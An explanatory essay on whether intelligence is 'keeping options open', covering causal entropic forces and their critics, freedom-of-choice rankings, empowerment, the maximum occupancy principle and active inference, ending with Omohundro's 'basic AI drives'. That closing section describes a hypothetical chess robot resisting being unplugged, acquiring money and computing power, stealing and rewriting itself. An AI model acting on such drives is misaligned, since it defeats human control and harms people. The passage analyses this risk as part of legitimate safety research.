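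The simulated crowds of Hornischer and colleagues raise the same issue. When an imagined walk in their program hits another agent, it bounces off elastically. By Kappen's argument, the exact path entropy of such walks would be the same everywhere, so it would exert no force on the agents. There is a force in the simulations because the program calculates it from how much space each walk covers. The chains and honeycombs are therefore evidence of what happens when agents seek room to spread out.

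In 2017, a programmer known as dyth on the code-sharing site GitHub began trying to reproduce the original box simulation from the published instructions, and was still working on it in late 2024. In November 2024, dyth wrote in the project's notes that the code could not reproduce the experiment reliably. That version estimated where the imagined walks were likely to end and moved the particle toward the most likely place. Dyth reported that the resulting arrow pointed the wrong way and suspected an error in the code. A reversed sign is one possible explanation, since the program in *Notes On Entropic Forcing* moves away from crowded outcomes and its author draws attention to the minus sign.

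By December the method had changed. The later notes by dyth describe compressing each walk to a few numbers, estimating the probability of whole walks, and using the results in the algorithm from the 2013 supplement. The particle still did not move to the centre, and the author was "not sure why" and asked for help. This is roughly what we would expect from Kappen's argument if the program came closer to measuring true path entropy, but a bug could produce the same result. One unfinished hobby project isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A reliable public replication would be easy to check, and after more than a decade the box ought to be the simplest case to replicate.

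The cart and pole may have a similar explanation. If a half-metre pole with a weight at the end starts a tenth of a degree from upright on a stationary cart, it will be about four degrees from upright after one second, roughly 42 times as far. If it starts a tenth of a degree from hanging straight down, it will swing within that tenth of a degree. Small kicks therefore lead to a much wider spread of final angles when the pole is up, and a program that measured the spread would favour lifting it.

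In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) deliberately built this sensitivity into their measure. They calculate how quickly small disturbances grow without correction from a controller, and their program steers toward states where that growth is fast but a controller can still contain it. With this as its only objective, a simulated humanoid got up off the ground and stayed upright. The result makes it plausible that a measure of future variety can lead to balancing, as Wissner-Gross and Freer hoped, though Shah and Tiomkin's measure differs from causal path entropy.

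### Where path entropy does vary

Kappen's result depends on the noise being the same everywhere. If some states have more branches than others, path entropy can differ from state to state even without walls. This is the case in the poverty model of Lade and colleagues, who called the 2013 claim about intelligent agents controversial.

Mann and Garnett applied the idea to groups of animals and people choosing between branching futures. In their simplest example, eight agents face two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to only one, but no agent knows which is which. Mann and Garnett assume that within each possible world every agent is equally likely to end up at any of the five final options, so each agent takes the door with four options with probability 4/5. Averaged over the two possible worlds, the chance that all eight go through the same door is about 17%, compared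 with less than 1% if each tossed a coin.

The cohesion comes from the way they average. In each possible world all the agents lean toward the same door, so they tend to stay together even though none of them knows which door is better. Mann and Garnett do not suggest that the agents work this out. They propose that evolution has produced social habits with the same effect, and they derive what such a habit might look like. If a agents have gone through door A and b through door B, and no branch of the future can die out, the next agent picks A with probability

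(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

With six agents through A and two through B, the next one chooses A 70% of the time. The rule is a form of Weber's law, the finding that people and animals judge a difference relative to the amount already there. Mann and Garnett cite studies in which insects, fish and humans follow others roughly in this way. Other studies have found that animals respond more sharply to a majority. Mann and Garnett think this could result from many small Weber-type decisions adding up. When they allow for branches that die out, the tendency toward consensus gets stronger, and a single agent that spots a threat is more likely to lead the rest of the group away from it.

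Mann and Garnett use path entropy more modestly than Wissner-Gross and Freer intended. For them, an observer can use it to make predictions while knowing as little as possible about the agents, and they see "no clear reason" for an individual to want greater entropy over its future paths. The model also has no clear way to represent a group whose members want different things. The model's success with Weber's law supports a statistical assumption about groups, and other models of social learning can produce similar rules.

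In Andrecut's 2025 simulations, agents wander around a square grid and stop while they are touching two others. Andrecut presented this as another case of entropy producing order, though the agents do not calculate path entropy. When the agents are scattered at random, about 59% of the grid has to be full before a connected cluster stretches from one side to the other, compared with about 46% when they wander first.

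Andrecut attributes the clustering to an attractive entropic force and supports this by calculating that the entropy of the arrangements around empty squares peaks at the same density, 46%. The stopping rule is a simpler explanation, because agents that wander into contact with two members of a cluster stay there.

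## Is keeping options open the same thing as intelligence?

Even if someone answered Kappen's objection with a measure of future variety that does make the pole stand up, Wissner-Gross's boldest claim, that intelligence *is* option-keeping, could still be false. It depends on whether the choices people recognise as intelligent are the ones that leave the most futures open. Marcus and Davis (2013) were the first prominent critics to raise this question, in their *New Yorker* essay *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*.

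### Invented physics

Marcus and Davis called the theory's physics "make-believe". No law of nature makes an unaided cart balance a pole, and the particles of a gas do not gather in the middle of a box. They added that the ideas behind the theory concern cosmological events, such as the formation of galaxies, and that nobody had found causal entropic processes in neurons or muscles.

Ball replied that physicists, including cosmologists and string theorists, often ask what would happen if a system obeyed a different rule, and that this helps them work out which features of a phenomenon are essential. He also thought this rule was worth exploring because physicists already predict the behaviour of photons by adding up contributions from every possible path. Davis attributed the disagreement to training. In a comment Ball quoted, he said physicists may be attracted to a short equation that produces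 something like elementary intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care very little about parsimony.

Ball defended the paper on these grounds, but he did not defend the Entropica video. A "what if" model is not a claim about real animals, yet the video compares the discs directly with animals that use tools and cooperate, so viewers will naturally take the model to explain the animals. He also wondered what use the tool puzzle could be to agriculture, one of the applications the video suggests, and complained that the video gives no indication of how Entropica works.

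Intelligence could still be the same thing as keeping options open, even if the force in Wissner-Gross's account is invented. Marcus and Davis accepted that the framework might be useful for AI even if the physics was wrong. They doubted it, partly because they thought that chess, language and stock trading rely on different principles. That argument is weaker now that developers use one general method to train language models that handle language, programming and mathematics, although they do not train these models to keep options open.

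### Grapes, weddings and motorways

Their everyday examples have lasted better. Apes prefer grapes to cucumbers, so an ape offered both takes the grape rather than waiting forever to keep the choice open.

A defender could reply that a well-fed ape can do more than a hungry one. According to Marcus and Davis, this is how Wissner-Gross interprets an ape that uses a stick to get food. The reply explains why apes eat, and it might even explain a preference for the grape, which contains more sugar. But an ape may also strongly prefer one of two equally nourishing foods that differ only in taste, even though both leave it with equally many futures.

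The remark about waiting forever also has some merit. The time horizon moves forward with the system, so once an agent reaches the place with the most open futures, it has no reason to leave. The particle in the box, for example, stays in the middle.

Marcus and Davis's other example is marriage. People who marry deliberately restrict their options, and they are not irrational or unintelligent for it. One could answer that marriage opens up other futures, such as raising children together, but Marcus and Davis object that the theory then needs a new account of what counts as an option in every new situation.

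Choosing a route across a city shows how this can happen. The side streets have dozens of turnings and the motorway has very few, but the motorway is faster and leaves the afternoon free. The side streets offer more options if we count turnings in the next ten minutes, but the motorway offers more if we count ways to spend the day. Someone who already knows that the motorway is the sensible choice will be tempted to count options over the whole day.

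The formula gives a single value for the path entropy once someone has fixed the time horizon and chosen how to describe the system, but Wissner-Gross and Freer give no general rule for making those two choices in real situations. In a fair test, researchers would make both choices before looking at the behaviour.

### Spending options to gain more

Wissner-Gross said in his TEDx talk that "intelligence doesn't like to get trapped", but he had an answer to examples like marriage, where people choose to limit their options. His driver in the tunnel and his investor both give up options for a while to have more later.

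An example shows when this works. Suppose a driver can stay in a town that offers three choices at every step, or enter a tunnel that is about to close. The tunnel takes two steps and offers no choices, but the city beyond it offers nine choices at every step. After three steps, staying gives 27 possible paths and the tunnel gives only 9. After four, both give 81. After five, staying gives 243 and the tunnel gives 729. A driver who tries to keep the most options open will therefore enter the tunnel if they look five steps ahead, but not if they look only three steps ahead.

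The entropy account can explain many apparent counterexamples, including studying for an exam, saving money and perhaps getting married, but only if giving up options now leads to more options later.

Suppose a woman expects to die tonight and can leave her savings either to her daughter or to a swindler who has been writing to her. She wants her daughter to have the money. She would have no later choices either way, so the two wills are tied if we count only her own futures. Counting other people's futures doesn't break the tie, because the money would give the swindler about as many new options as it would give her daughter. Given what she wants, leaving the money to her daughter is the more intelligent choice, but the number of futures can't explain why.

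### Checkmate

The rules of chess include a final choice of this kind. Players value mobility, roughly the number of moves available to their pieces. On an empty board, a knight has eight moves from the centre and only two from a corner. For much of a game, then, a player who keeps options open will often play sensibly.

Now suppose that White has a king on g1, a rook on a1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has only a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7, which block the king from moving off the back rank. It is White's turn, and there are 20 legal moves. The game continues after 19 of them, but rook to a8 is checkmate and ends it. A player who wanted only to keep the game's futures open would therefore avoid the winning move.

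Wissner-Gross answers that people try to win at chess for "worldly goods" outside the game. That may be true of a professional playing for prize money, but it doesn't explain programs whose whole world is the board, and such programs play chess extremely well.

Counting possible futures also fails to distinguish a win from a draw. Checkmate is a win and stalemate, where the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, is a draw, yet both leave zero continuations. A programmer could attach extra futures to a win, but that would indirectly give the program the goal of winning.

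### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Legg and Hutter's rival definition handles these cases easily. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They reached this wording after surveying about 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and had called it "fairly mainstream" in the earlier *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*.

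Their mathematical version gives each agent a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment, which supplies observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple environments count for much more.

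The score covers everything from the simplest reactive agents to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gets the highest possible score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that nobody can use the score directly to evaluate real agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simplicity, to justify how the score weights those environments.

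Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an ability, while Wissner-Gross identifies it with pursuing one particular objective, keeping options open. An agent that always pursues that objective does well in environments that reward staying where many routes are open, but it gets no reward in environments that reward only entering a dead end. An agent that can learn what each environment rewards does well in both.

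Their scheme allows keeping options open as one possible goal. An environment could reward a program for keeping many futures possible, and a program that swung the pole upright would then score well. But the program would succeed by accurately predicting what each push on the cart does, and a designer who wanted the pole to spin could use the same predictions.

On the other hand, Legg and Hutter take rewards as given and do not explain where goals come from. Wissner-Gross was trying to explain intelligence without assuming rewards. In his talk he imagined aliens who watch the Earth through telescopes for billions of years. Asteroids keep hitting the planet until about 2000, when the ones on a collision course begin to swerve away or explode. The aliens know nothing about human beings, so they need a physical theory of what is happening, and a drive toward open futures might be a good one.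 But the aliens would see the same thing if people deflected asteroids simply because they wanted to live.

### Counting the items on a menu

Economists and philosophers have studied a similar problem for decades. They ask how much freedom a *menu*, a set of options from which a person will choose one, offers. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) distinguished the value of freedom in itself from its usefulness for getting other things.

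Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three conditions that all sound reasonable:

- Any two menus with only one option offer the same amount of freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- If two menus gain the same new option, or lose an option they share, the comparison between them does not change.

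Together these conditions allow only one ranking, by number of options. Suppose there are four ways of getting to work: walking, cycling, the train and the bus. By the first condition, walking alone and cycling alone are equal. Adding the train to both makes {walk, train} equal to {cycle, train}. The train alone also equals the bus alone, and adding cycling to both makes {cycle, train} equal to {cycle, bus}. So {walk, train} equals {cycle, bus}, even though they share no options. The same reasoning makes all menus of the same size equal, and the second condition puts larger menus above smaller ones.

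Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, found that the first condition rules out most rankings even when the other two are replaced with weaker versions that few people would dispute. The only rankings left were counting the options, counting them up to some maximum, and treating all menus as equal. Counting therefore makes sense for someone who knows nothing about the options except how many there are.

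The result carries over to futures. When all the paths are equally likely, path entropy ranks situations in the same order as counting the paths does. Otherwise it also depends on their probabilities, but it never depends on how good the paths are or how much they differ. A prisoner who tosses a coin a hundred times has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences ahead, with an entropy of about 69 nats. A graduate with a thousand equally likely careers ahead has an entropy of about 6.9 nats, and so has much less future freedom by this measure.

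Sen objected to counting options because how free a person is depends on the value of those options. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, credits him with starting a large body of work that ranks menus of options by people's preferences. The simplest such method judges a menu by its best option and ignores the rest. Foster gives the example of Jill, who wants to be a civil engineer. By this method, she is no worse off if engineering is the only job open to her than if she can choose from many careers.

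Preferences can also change to fit the circumstances. In Costella's example, Bob wants to be a doctor until a new government bans medical education, and then comes to prefer farming. If we judge his options by his new preference, the ban has not reduced his freedom. Costella argues that preference-based rankings can avoid this result if they account for what an option contributes to a person's self-expression.

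Most people seem to judge freedom by counting options. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira and colleagues asked people in several countries to compare menus of options on behalf of others. A large majority ranked the menus' freedom by size. Respondents varied much more in how they ranked the same menus for welfare. So a count of futures may be a fair measure of what people mean by freedom, but a poor guide to which menu they would consider better for someone.

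Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, identify a case in which freedom and welfare do go together. They study rules that turn people's stated preferences into outcomes and under which nobody gains by lying. When any outcome could be a person's favourite, one rule is always at least as good for that person as another if and only if it offers them every option the other does, whatever other people want. Having more options is not enough, because someone who loses one excellent option and gains ten poor ones ends up with a worse outcome.

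### Not knowing what you will want

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) explained why a sensible person might want more options without valuing them for their own sake. He showed that someone who likes flexibility, and whose choices between sets of options are consistent in certain ways, behaves as if uncertain about their future tastes.

Suppose you are booking a restaurant for next week. On the night, you are equally likely to want fish or meat, and you will value the dish you want at 10 and the other at 2. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 6 on average. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because you will always get what you want, so the flexibility is worth 4. If you already know that you will want fish, the flexibility is worth nothing. A third dish that you would never order is also worth nothing, even though it gives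 you another option.

This way of valuing options agrees with counting them in the extreme case where an agent has no idea what it will want. Suppose there are ten options, and your favourite will be worth 10, the next 9, and so on down to 1, but you don't know which will be which. A menu of one option is worth 5.5 on average, two are worth 7.3, five are worth 9.2 and all ten are worth 10. Only the number of options matters, though each one adds less than the one before. Foster notes that counting can emerge in the same way from a proposal by the economist Kenneth Arrow, if every possible order of preference is equally likely. So it is reasonable for an agent this ignorant of its future wants to keep as many options open as possible. As the agent learns more about what it will want, the number of options becomes a worse guide.

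Kreps also assumes that you choose from the menu yourself, whereas Foster considers what happens if nature chooses at random. If a waiter brings a random dish, adding a dish worth 2 to a menu whose only dish is worth 10 lowers the average value of your meal from 10 to 6. This is a serious problem for causal path entropy, because its paths come from random kicks. Having many possible futures is useful to an agent that can choose among them, but otherwise the extra futures may just be more ways for things to go wrong.

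People sometimes prefer to have fewer options, even when they make the choice themselves. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's theory to include people who prefer commitment in some circumstances. For example, a dieter who expects to be tempted by dessert may pick a restaurant that serves none. Some of the promises in a marriage similarly rule out later options.

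In *Engines Of Freedom*, his essay for Edge, Wissner-Gross argued that destructive behaviour would be "highly unintelligent" because it tends to be hard to reverse and so reduces future freedom of action. Kreps's theory supports part of this. An agent that doesn't know what it will want later has good reason to avoid actions it cannot undo. That reason weakens as the agent becomes more certain, and a surgeon who is sure that an appendix is about to burst should take it out. It also matters whose freedom is at stake. Wissner-Gross suggested that, for safety, designers should consider building machines that maximise humanity's future freedom of action instead of their own. He expected even selfish machines to treat others well, because this would make higher intelligences more likely to treat them well too. But a destructive act may barely reduce the freedom of the one who commits it. An arsonist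 who plans a fire carefully and escapes may destroy many options for other people while losing hardly any of his own, and his crime would not show that he was unintelligent.

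## How do later theories measure future freedom of action?

Causal path entropy counts variety the same way whether it comes from an agent's choices or from chance. Suppose two rooms have four levers each. In the first, the levers do nothing, and the floor moves the agent at random to one of eight places. In the second, each lever opens a different exit. If the agent pulls levers at random, the entropy of where it ends up is ln 8 (2.08 nats) in the first room and ln 4 (1.39 nats) in the second, so the room where the agent has no control scores higher.

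### Empowerment

One solution came eight years before *Causal Entropic Forces*. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed in *Empowerment* a measure that counts only the variety an agent can produce and perceive. They thought sugar helps a bacterium, status a chimpanzee and money a person in the same way, by providing more options. They could not simply count the available actions, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several.

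They borrowed their solution from the theory of communication. The agent's actions are treated like a message, and whatever its sensors register some steps later is the received signal. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that the actions could carry about the later state:

E(s) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here H(S′) is the entropy of the later state, and H(S′ | A) is the entropy that remains once the agent's actions are known. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. In the room with the random floor, knowing the lever choice doesn't help predict the landing place, so empowerment is 2.08 − 2.08 = 0. In the room with four exits, the lever choice determines the later state, so empowerment is 1.39 − 0 = 1.39.

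Control can also be partial. Suppose each lever opens its own exit 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. The entropy of the final exit is still 1.39 nats, but 0.94 of that remains once we know the lever, so empowerment is only 0.45 nats. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states an agent can bring about. By this measure, four unreliable exits count as about 1.6 reliable ones.

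The agent must also be able to perceive the effects of its actions. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, this ability adds nothing to your empowerment. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) describes empowerment as measuring the options "available and visible" to an organism.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so someone in a room with four exits has the same empowerment whether or not they leave. An agent that seeks empowerment usually moves to whichever state within reach has the highest empowerment score. Jung and colleagues calculated these scores for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 cells, looking three steps ahead. The centre generally scored higher than the corners, as it does for the particle in the box. But a waiting passenger raised the score of the pick-up point and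 of cells up to two moves away, because the taxi could do something there that it could not do elsewhere. Once the passenger was aboard, the destination's score rose too. A taxi driver would head for the same places, although the calculation included no reward for delivering anyone. However, the designers had already made those places unusual by including special actions for picking up and dropping off, and by sending the taxi back to the centre after a delivery.

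Agents can also raise their empowerment by changing their surroundings. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put empowerment-seeking agents in a world of movable blocks. Agents with different bodies produced recognisably different structures.

Empowerment has limits as a guide to action. In their introduction to the subject, *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not seek a goal someone else has in mind unless that goal happens to be a highly empowered state. It also has no built-in incentive to explore, unlike the machines with curiosity rewards discussed later, so if it already has plenty of control where it is, it will tend to stay there, however little it knows about the rest of the world.

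The original definition also assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two doors is unlocked. An agent that can look first fully controls whether it ends up inside, so its empowerment is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An agent that must commit to a door beforehand gets in only half the time when it tries, so its empowerment is 0.22 nats. Most early work used this "open-loop" kind of empowerment, in which the agent commits beforehand, because it is easier to calculate. More recently, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) used the "closed-loop" kind to measure a person's empowerment, since people watch what happens and adjust.

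### A causal entropic force with the noise removed

In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) related empowerment to causal entropic forces. Their general formula has three settings: how long the agent acts, how long a gap follows, and which later states count. In ordinary empowerment, the agent acts throughout and only the final state counts. If the agent instead acts only once, at the start, and the whole path afterwards counts, they call the result a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing. The score then measures how much of the later path depends on that initial kick, and excludes variation the agent did not cause.

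For an agent whose pushes are weak, they show that all these quantities take the same form:

C = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ)

Each term stands for one way of influencing the system. ρᵢ measures how strongly that influence shows up in the later states, and σᵢ is the share of its limited power that the agent devotes to that influence. For example, the formula gives 0.35 nats if a typical push changes the final angle of a pole by about as much as the noise in measuring it, and 2.31 nats if the same push changes the angle ten times as much. An agent that maximises C therefore looks for states in which small actions have large effects, such as a pole balanced upright.

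Tiomkin and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that started hanging down. The motor was too weak to lift it directly, and the program looked only half a second ahead. With ordinary empowerment as its objective, the program swung the pendulum back and forth until it reached the top after about 13 seconds, then held it there with tiny corrections. The kicked version reached the top in about 10 seconds. With ordinary empowerment, the program also balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. The double pendulum is much harder to control because its motion can be chaotic.

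The results with these pendulums, like those with Shah and Tiomkin's humanoid, do not resolve Kappen's objection to the original formula, because the program maximised the system's sensitivity to control rather than the quantity in that formula. The program also had access to the pendulum's equations of motion.

Empowerment also has a flat-landscape problem. Jung and colleagues note that in a continuous world without noise, every action leads to a slightly different state, so every action counts as distinct and empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. They add a little artificial noise, which in effect sets how different two outcomes must be before the agent can tell them apart.

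### The maximum occupancy principle

An agent that has found the most empowered state has little reason to leave it. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) designed the *maximum occupancy principle* to produce livelier behaviour. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, they propose that agents act to fill as much of the space of possible actions and states as they can over the long run. On this view, eating is a means to keep moving rather than the goal of movement.

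The value of a state s is

V(s) = E [ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

where the sum runs over all future time steps and E is the average over what might happen. H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at step t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the uncertainty about the next state once it has acted. The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant steps count for less, which replaces the sharp horizon τ.

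The two weights make a large difference in the rooms with levers. The table gives single-step scores, in nats, for an agent that uses the four levers equally often.

| Measure | Useless levers, random floor | Four working exits |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the outcome | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 1.39 |
| Occupancy, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Occupancy, α = 1, β = 1 | 3.47 | 1.39 |
| Occupancy, α = 1, β = −1 | −0.69 | 1.39 |

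When β is zero, the random floor brings no reward, but useless levers bring as much as working ones. Setting β to one gives the random room an even greater advantage than plain entropy does. A negative β penalises unpredictable results, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that this approximates empowerment. But their theory requires β to be zero or more, and they used zero in most of their experiments.

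### Four rooms, a cat and a fence

In their main demonstration, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues placed agents in a grid of four connected rooms with a little food in a corner of each. An agent can move in eight directions or stay put. Every step uses a unit of energy, and an agent with none left cannot move. The researchers compared an occupancy agent (α = 1, β = 0) with one that sought food as a reward and another that moved at random. They made the reward-seeker act randomly just often enough that it survived about as long as the occupancy agent.

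The occupancy agent stored up energy, travelled through all four rooms and, unless the meals were very small, eventually visited every cell. When its energy ran low, it stopped wandering and went straight to food. The reward-seeker spent most of its time near one food source, and the random walker died before it had seen much of the grid. The reward-seeker's failure to travel isn't a flaw, since it did what its designers asked. The occupancy agent's search for food is more telling, because its objective doesn't include food.

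In another version, one of the rooms moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell whatever it tried to do. When β was above zero, this room attracted the agent, which spent more time there as β increased. Raising γ reduced that time. An agent that planned far enough ahead avoided the room because it could not rely on reaching food from a place where its actions had no effect. Long-term planning can therefore correct the preference for noise, but only where noise threatens the agent's energy supply.

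The occupancy agents also varied their methods. One played a mouse that lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it, and it went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. An agent rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. When balancing a pole on a cart, the reward-seeking agent held the pole almost upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side as far as it safely could. The 2013 simulation used a different idea of freedom, and its cart kept the pole upright.

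Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also describe a "basic form of altruism". An agent could open or close a fence that confined a pet, and the pet's location was part of the state. With β at zero, the fence was open about half the time. With β at one, the agent almost always left it open, although this meant giving up some use of the lever. But the pet moved at random, so the agent was only letting more randomness into its surroundings, and it would have done the same for a ball rolling in the wind.

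### Why these agents avoid death

In all these simulations, a dead agent has only one action, which is to stay where it is forever. A choice with one option has zero entropy, so the agent receives no reward after it dies. An agent that maximises occupancy will therefore usually avoid death without a separate instruction to survive.

Such an agent usually stays alive because survival is an instrumental goal for it, but it will choose a shorter life with more available actions if it discounts the future steeply enough. Suppose β is zero and γ is 0.9, and the agent must choose between two sealed rooms. The first offers four actions at every step and endless food, which makes it worth ln 4 × 10, or 13.9 nats. The second offers nine actions but has food for only five steps, which makes it worth 9.0 nats, so the agent chooses the first. If the food in the second room lasts ten steps, that room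 is worth 14.3 nats, and the agent goes there and starves. With γ at 0.99, it would choose the first room, which would be worth 138.6 nats against 21.0 for the second.

### Active inference and hidden food

The main rival to these theories in neuroscience is *active inference*. An active inference agent has beliefs about what it cannot observe directly and a built-in distribution over the states it expects to be in, which works like a set of preferences. A warm-blooded animal, for instance, "expects" a certain body temperature. The agent picks actions with a low *expected free energy*, which is the sum of *risk*, or how far the states it predicts depart from those it prefers, and *ambiguity*, or how uninformative its observations are likely to be.

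Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that both active inference and empowerment produced much less varied behaviour than occupancy. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objected that the agents in this comparison could observe everything. The ambiguity term has no effect under that condition, so the comparison left out much of what active inference is designed to do.

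*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) partly answers this with a comparison on a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step, each source had a 20% chance of switching between full and empty, and an agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. The agent used one unit of energy per step, gained 15 from a meal and could store up to 30.

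The occupancy agent visited both food sources in 94% of its runs and travelled between them 13.3 times per thousand steps. The empowerment agent went to one source and made short trips around it. The active inference agent's behaviour depended on its inverse temperature, d, which sets how strictly it picks the action it rates best. At d = 0.5 it roamed widely and survived for 539 steps on average. At d = 10 it survived for 4,883 steps but spent 99.8% of its time on one food source. At d = 0.8 it lived about as long as the occupancy agent but made only 3.8 trips between the sources per thousand steps, and it stood on food 41% of the time, compared with 26% for the occupancy agent.

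Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that occupancy agents both survive and explore, while active inference agents have to trade one for the other. Their conclusion is fair for agents with matched lifespans. But Moreno-Bote helped originate the occupancy principle, and wide travel is close to what that principle maximises. Someone who cared mainly about staying alive would prefer the active inference agent at d = 10.

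The empowerment agent was also at a disadvantage because it looked only five steps ahead, while the other agents effectively planned about 100 steps ahead. The two food sources are eight moves apart, so when the agent was at one, it could not take the other into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote kept the horizon short to limit the computation. With five actions, there are 3,125 five-step sequences and almost 10 million ten-step sequences, and the program has to work through them separately for every state. The result is better evidence of how hard empowerment is to calculate than of what an agent with a longer horizon would do.

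### Entropy under a constraint

Kiefer argues that the three theories have more in common than these contests suggest, because each maximises entropy under some constraint. Empowerment maximises the variety of later observations, provided the agent's actions control them. Active inference keeps beliefs and plans as open as possible, provided they fit the agent's model of the world, which includes the agent's preferred states.

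Kiefer finds an implicit constraint in how the occupancy principle treats death. When a real animal dies, it decomposes and its molecules spread into the surroundings, which raises the entropy of the whole system. An agent that only maximized entropy should therefore favor death. In the simulations, death is unattractive only because the programmers gave dead agents no actions and no further entropy. They had already made the agent's continued existence matter when they divided the world into an agent that acts and an environment that responds.

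The argument is strongest against versions that count the entropy of the surroundings. With β at zero, decomposition adds nothing to the score, since a corpse doesn't choose what its molecules do. But that supports Kiefer's broader point, because the agent survives only if the theory counts the agent's choices and ignores the rest of nature. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote largely accept the comparison, agreeing that active inference builds the pressure to survive into the agent's preferences and that the occupancy principle builds it into the rule for terminal states.

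In all three theories, someone has to define which changes count as an agent's actions and when the agent has ceased to exist before its freedom of action can be measured. This matters for Wissner-Gross's hope of getting purposeful behaviour from physics alone, because physics does not supply those definitions.

### What the designer still chooses

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote write that the occupancy principle has no parameter to tune. They did not adjust any to get their results, but they did set β to zero and γ to 0.99. An occupancy agent's score also depends on which actions the designer lists. If the designer adds a duplicate of one lever in the room with four exits, the score can rise from ln 4 (1.39 nats) to ln 5 (1.61 nats), although the agent can't go anywhere new and its empowerment stays at 1.39 nats.

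Empowerment avoids that problem, but its designer must choose how far ahead to look, which sensors to include and, in a continuous world, how much noise to add. With a horizon of one step, a passenger two cells away would not affect a taxi's empowerment. The choice of sensors can also predetermine the result. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as different actions only if the agent senses its hands as well as the visible page.

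Active inference leaves the most to the designer, who has to specify the preferred states. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried to minimize this by making every state equally preferable except running out of energy, to which they gave a probability of one in a million. By their equations, this preference implies a penalty of about 1,382 for dying. With that penalty, the agent lived far longer but moved around very little. With no penalty, it rated being nearly starved above being well fed, except at the higher settings of d. They used a penalty of 100 in the main comparison because the agent then both survived and explored.

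## Why might agents with unrelated goals seek the same resources and options?

The agents in the empowerment and occupancy simulations sought control or variety because their designers had made that the objective. A separate argument is that most agents whose goals have nothing to do with options, such as winning at chess or calculating pi, would seek options anyway. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom (2012) refined it in *The Superintelligent Will*.

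### The chess robot

Omohundro used the word *drive* for a tendency that an AI system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. In a 2008 talk about the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), his main example was a robot that wants only to win chess games. Nobody has told it to value its own survival, but it can't win games once it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power would help it find better moves, and, as he added in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), money would pay for chess books and tutors. Unless its designers give it a reason to care about other people, it has no objection to stealing.

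The robot also has a strong reason to improve itself. Suppose it can spend ten hours rewriting its search program and then play 1% more games per hour. It would make up the missed games after about 1,000 hours and come out ahead from then on. But a mistake that changed the robot's goal would last just as long, so Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves carefully and work out exactly what their goals are before changing anything.

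He also expected them to become more like the rational agents of economic theory, which assign each outcome a number, its *utility*, and choose the action with the highest average utility. An agent whose preferences don't fit this pattern can waste its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in a circle without ending up better off.

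### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

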